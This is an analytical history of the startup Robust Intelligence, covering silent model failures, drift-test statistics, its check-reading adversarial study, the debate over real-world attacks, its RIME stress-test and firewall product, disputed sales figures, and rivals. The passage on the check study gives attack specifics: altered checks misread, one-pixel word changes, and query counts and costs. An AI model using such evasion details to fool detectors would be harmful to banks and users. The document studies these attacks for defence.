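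Nobody knows how many failures stay hidden. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week study of a single system of AI agents, could count only failures that had been detected by the end. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, argues that engineers fix the failures their monitoring catches, while silent ones persist and rarely enter the records. Counts based on those records will therefore tend to be too low.

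### Loud failures and false alarms

Many AI failures are loud rather than silent. Oshiba himself warns in his post that bugs and broken data pipelines will crash a system "all the time". Engineers promptly investigated all the loud faults in *FailureAtlas*, which included a storm of repeated requests. Whether a failure stays silent also depends on how long it takes to learn the true answer. The owner of a model that predicts ad clicks can measure its accuracy nearly in real time. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so the founders' argument is much stronger for lending models.

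If a company tests 50 inputs every day at the usual 5 percent level, it should expect two or three false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. It can use a stricter threshold of 0.1 percent for each input, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent a day. But it would then miss more real shifts. In the house example, with 100 houses in each sample, the gap would have to exceed about 0.28 instead of 0.19 to trigger an alarm.

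With a very large sample, the test picks up changes too small to matter. With 100,000 houses in each sample, a gap of about 0.006 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Rabanser and colleagues found a real but harmless shift in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To tell harmless shifts from damaging ones, they had to obtain correct labels for a small fraction of the new data and check the model's answers against them.

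## How did the company present and sell itself before generative AI?

Robust Intelligence began by offering businesses a defence against attackers. By the end of 2021 it was mainly selling quality control for models, probably because its first customer wanted that.

Its first big prospect was the bank JPMorgan Chase. In late 2019, Singer prepared a pitch that also served as a trial and revealed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models. According to Warner, the bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it did not currently need such a product.

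Coughran, the Sequoia partner, then introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security, who expected the need to come sooner than most people thought. In February 2020 he told Singer he would have a budget in six months. The pandemic began a month later, and the bank came back only after Robust Intelligence had delivered to another customer.

### The launch and the check study

The company publicly announced itself in October 2020. Global Venturing reported that it had 15 employees and ten clients, had raised $14 million in its first two funding rounds, and was working on tools "to prevent malicious attacks on enterprise AI models". Singer told Forbes that his new challenge after tenure was "securing artificial intelligence".

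*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase et al., 2020), released the same week, gave a concrete example of the threat by testing software that reads text from black-and-white images. All six authors listed Robust Intelligence as an affiliation, and four of them were probably the company's founders.

Banks use check-reading software when a customer deposits a check by photo. The software reads the amount twice, once in digits and once in words, and flags the check if the two disagree. The researchers licensed a commercial system of the kind major American banks use and gave it 111 slightly altered checks. It misread both amounts as the same wrong figure on 19 of them (17 percent), including a $401 check that it read as $701.

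They also tested Tesseract, a popular free text-recognition program, on 100 printed words that it had read correctly. For about half of them, changing one pixel made it output a different English word. All the words had four letters, and the share would probably be lower for longer words, which are less likely to differ from another word by a single letter, as "cold" and "gold" do.

The software also often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. The paper reports that it did so for 76.5 percent of the checks it misread, but no whole number of checks out of 19 gives that figure, so the share can only be taken as about three-quarters.

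### Would a fraudster bother?

The study cites $1.3 billion in American check fraud in 2018 as a reason for concern. But it also describes itself as the first work on attacks against images of this kind, so fraudsters had presumably stolen that money by ordinary means. They would need a reason to switch to a harder method.

The new method took an average of more than 10,000 test readings for each check misread with high confidence. The researchers also had licensed software that reported its own confidence, which a person depositing a check by phone doesn't normally see. The paper calls the cost of each reading significant but gives no price. At a hypothetical three cents each, 10,000 readings would cost $300, the amount a fraudster would gain by changing $401 to $701. Larger checks would bring in more money but might also attract more scrutiny.

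*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics in practice, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Hyrum Anderson, one of the co-authors, was working at Robust Intelligence when the paper came out. The company publicized the paper's argument, even though it undercut the company's own launch, by hosting a webinar with several of the co-authors, *“Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients,” a fireside chat with the co-authors*.

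In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues say they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

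This evidence can miss successful attacks. A really good adversarial example would make the detector confident that a fake page was safe, so the page wouldn't be among the uncertain ones. An attack that nobody noticed wouldn't get into a database of incidents either. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients, as the academic attacks often do, is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their argument about the effort an attack takes is more persuasive. An attacker usually has to beat a whole system, not just a model. A spammer on Facebook, for example, has to get past several layers of filtering that mix machine learning with other techniques. People who know the field can also do well without sophisticated algorithms. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise.

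Other research has reached roughly similar conclusions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to AI used in business, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is common. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many of these threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a cheaper defence outside the model works better. They also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

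The check study showed that a commercial system had a weakness, but it gave banks little reason to think that criminals would exploit it soon. The engineer at JPMorgan Chase may have been right about 2019.

The phishing data is better support for the product Robust Intelligence went on to sell. If most difficult inputs are merely unfamiliar, software that flags unfamiliar inputs would often be useful, whether or not anyone is attacking.

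### What Expedia bought

The online travel company Expedia became the first paying customer in September 2020, a month before the launch, after a cold approach on LinkedIn. Warner writes that Expedia's vice president of data science wanted the product for quality assurance, perhaps more than for security. Many of his staff had doctorates and were excellent researchers but lacked coding expertise, and he hoped the software would find problems in the models they were building. One use of those models was to predict whether a customer would book a room at a given price.

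The company presented itself to the press as a defence against malicious attacks, but by this account its only sale at that point had been to a customer who mainly wanted fewer mistakes.

The product he had bought didn't exist yet. The founders had used Figma, a program for designing screens, to make a mock-up that looked real. Warner says Expedia accepted that the product was at an early stage, but doesn't make clear whether Expedia knew how early. Expedia supplied sample data, which was enough to test the technology but not to get it working at scale. The founders hoped the contract negotiations would go slowly so that the engineers could catch up.

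Three months before the planned delivery, probably around the start of 2021, seven of the twelve staff left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had brought in only one customer. Singer and Oshiba considered returning the investors' money but decided to continue, and the remaining five people delivered on time.

Warner's accounts of the mock-up and the walkout are fairly believable, because she was writing for the company's main investor, which had little reason to invent them. Her account of the economic background is less reliable. She describes Singer looking for his first customers amid high interest rates and inflation, but both were very low in the United States in 2020.

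### Stress tests and a firewall

In a May 2021 post introducing the Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME), Robust Intelligence pitched it as quality control, comparing its place in a model's development to the stage at which a software team runs quality assurance. The post still warned of users who might feed a model hostile inputs, and of an unsafe file format popular with data scientists. But attackers were now one item on a list of problems that began with poor accuracy for particular groups of users.

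In its general account of itself, Robust Intelligence described data science teams that spent most of their time "firefighting and debugging AI model failures", and didn't mention hackers. A note by Caulfield in *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast*, a programme from the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise described a firewall that protects AI from making mistakes.

Robust Intelligence's undated manual, *Product Overview*, describes RIME's two parts. One of them, the stress test, ran hundreds of checks on a model and its data before the model went into production. Some checks altered the inputs to test how the model's answers changed. Each check produced a severity score based on both how much a fault affected the model and how common the fault was.

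The manual doesn't give a formula, but multiplying a fault's effect by its frequency shows why both matter. For example, a fault that changes 30 percent of the predictions it touches but occurs in only 1 record in 1,000 spoils 3 predictions in every 10,000. A fault that changes only 5 percent but occurs in 1 record in 10 spoils 50 in every 10,000. An engineer who looked only at the size of the effect would fix the less harmful one first.

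How much the stress test could find depended on what the customer supplied. With access to the model, the software could try altered inputs on it directly. With only the model's past predictions, it had to estimate the effect of each weakness statistically. With neither, it could check only the quality of the data and whether the data had drifted.

The second part, the AI firewall, worked on live data. It took its settings from the stress test results, to protect each model against its own weaknesses. In real-time mode, the firewall could flag a suspect input, block it, or replace the suspect entry with an estimate. A slower mode, continuous testing, analysed logs of past predictions. It could reveal a decline in the model's performance but couldn't stop an individual bad input.

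Imputation is the riskiest of the three responses. If an insurance form gives an age of 1,985 and the software substitutes a typical age of 45, a 36-year-old may pay too much. This is another silent failure, because the calculation runs smoothly and the premium looks normal. The firewall could log its actions, so someone who checked the log could find the error later.

The company first pitched its product to the data scientists who built the models, though a security department might well have approved the purchase. Robust Intelligence's *Head in the Clouds* (2022) describes RIME Lite, a reduced version that data scientists could install on their own machines and use to test a model within minutes. The company was starting dozens of trials a month. Customers could run the full version on their own infrastructure, since many didn't want sensitive data to leave their network.

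### The $30 million round and the sales figures

In December 2021 the company raised $30 million in a Series B led by the investment firm Tiger Global, and the earlier investors also took part. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) reported that most of the money would go into product development and the rest into sales, and named PayPal and the German manufacturer Bosch as users. Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m* mistakenly calls the round a Series A.

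The reports of the company's size around these two announcements are hard to reconcile.

| Period and source | Customers | Staff | Product or sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020, Global Venturing | 10 | 15, due to double | A first set of security products |
| September 2020 to early 2021, Warner | 1 | 12, then 5 | A mock-up, then a product in development |
| December 2021, Calcalist | Dozens | About 50 developers | A firewall that corrects data in real time |
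| December 2021, Globes | Dozens, all paying | 50 developers | A firewall and stress tests |
| About January 2022, Calcalist | Dozens | 50 in all | "Tens of millions" of dollars in sales |

The ten clients of 2020 probably included companies that were trying the technology or discussing it without paying. Global Venturing says only that the company was working with them, while Warner counts sales. The products are harder to explain because, if Warner is right, the company had no working firewall to sell. It clearly had working code for attacking models by October 2020, since the check study depended on it, and some of that code may have gone into an early stress tester.

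The figures for late 2021 have smaller problems. The company can't have had both 50 developers and 50 employees in all, because Singer told Calcalist that he also had a sales team. Globes reported that the company worked with dozens of Fortune 500 and Fortune 100 companies, but its examples include government agencies and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, while the Fortune 500 ranks American companies.

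The claim of "tens of millions" in sales is the most doubtful. It implies at least $20 million, less than a year after the company delivered its first product. With 40 customers, that would average $500,000 each, about what Expedia, the best-documented customer, might have saved in a year. Robust Intelligence's *Trusted by leading companies* says the software saved Expedia the work of more than two data scientists annually, and two data scientists might cost an American company half a million dollars. But Expedia had hundreds of models in production. Most customers would have had far fewer, so they would probably have saved less.

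Warner's account also casts doubt on the figure. She says that, a year later, a multi-year contract worth at least $1 million would have made a customer one of the company's biggest. Dozens of earlier customers are unlikely to have averaged half that amount in a single year. The figure might be the total value of contracts running over several years, or it might be an exaggeration. The interviewer states it without quoting Singer.

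Singer boasted to Calcalist that Robust Intelligence emailed companies it had never met, showed them their systems' failures, and turned them into customers within three or four weeks. Neither of the two sales with a known history was that fast. Expedia took months to get from agreement to delivery, and JPMorgan Chase took much longer to persuade. But both were early sales, and a free trial that runs in minutes could have made later ones much quicker.

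### Was it the first AI firewall?

In the same interview, Singer said of AI firewalls that "we're the only ones who are making them". Robust Intelligence (2024) later claimed to have developed the industry's first AI firewall, and Cisco repeats the claim.

Other companies were already selling much of what RIME did. DataRobot (2019) announced a product for deploying and monitoring models in September 2019, when Robust Intelligence was a few months old. Arthur, a New York company founded in 2018, also monitored models in production. Its chief executive said it let customers know that their models were "not going off the rails", according to Built In's *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*. When Arthur raised another $15 million, it talked about catching small inaccuracies before they became million-dollar problems. This is very close to the silent-failure argument.

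CalypsoAI, founded in 2018 according to SecurityWeek, was the closest rival. By July 2020 it had served paying customers for about a year, mainly in the federal government and financial services, according to Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* (2020). Pulse 2.0's *AI And ML Monitoring Company CalypsoAI Raises $13 Million* says the company's approach allowed for both stress tests and continuous monitoring, and that it was also working on defences against adversarial attacks. CalypsoAI (2021) also claimed a first, in terms narrow enough to be hard to disprove, when it announced "the first secure end-to-end AI security tool".

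Robust Intelligence therefore wasn't the first to sell stress tests, monitoring or AI security. It may have been the first to sell software called an "AI firewall". It may also have been the first to block or correct a model's inputs as they arrived, using settings from a stress test of the same model. Arthur and DataRobot, by contrast, promoted monitoring, which tells people about a problem and leaves them to deal with it.

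### January 2023

The business grew through 2022, and by January 2023 Singer thought he was about to sign a multi-year contract with a large consulting and systems integration firm. He had taken his staff to Las Vegas and they were going to celebrate that evening, but then the firm's head of AI called. According to Warner, the firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where everyone had been talking about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The chief executive doubted that a product for predictive AI was still relevant.

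Singer realized that other clients would think the same. "All the customers were on hold," he told Warner, because they would spend money only on generative AI and didn't yet know what they would build with it. Oshiba took two engineers and set out to make a working firewall for language models in six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it. The company again made security central to its pitch, and one of Singer's main warnings was that private data could leak.

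Singer accepted a $400 million bid from Cisco in the summer of 2024. Harvard Magazine dates the sale to August, and Cisco dates it to October.
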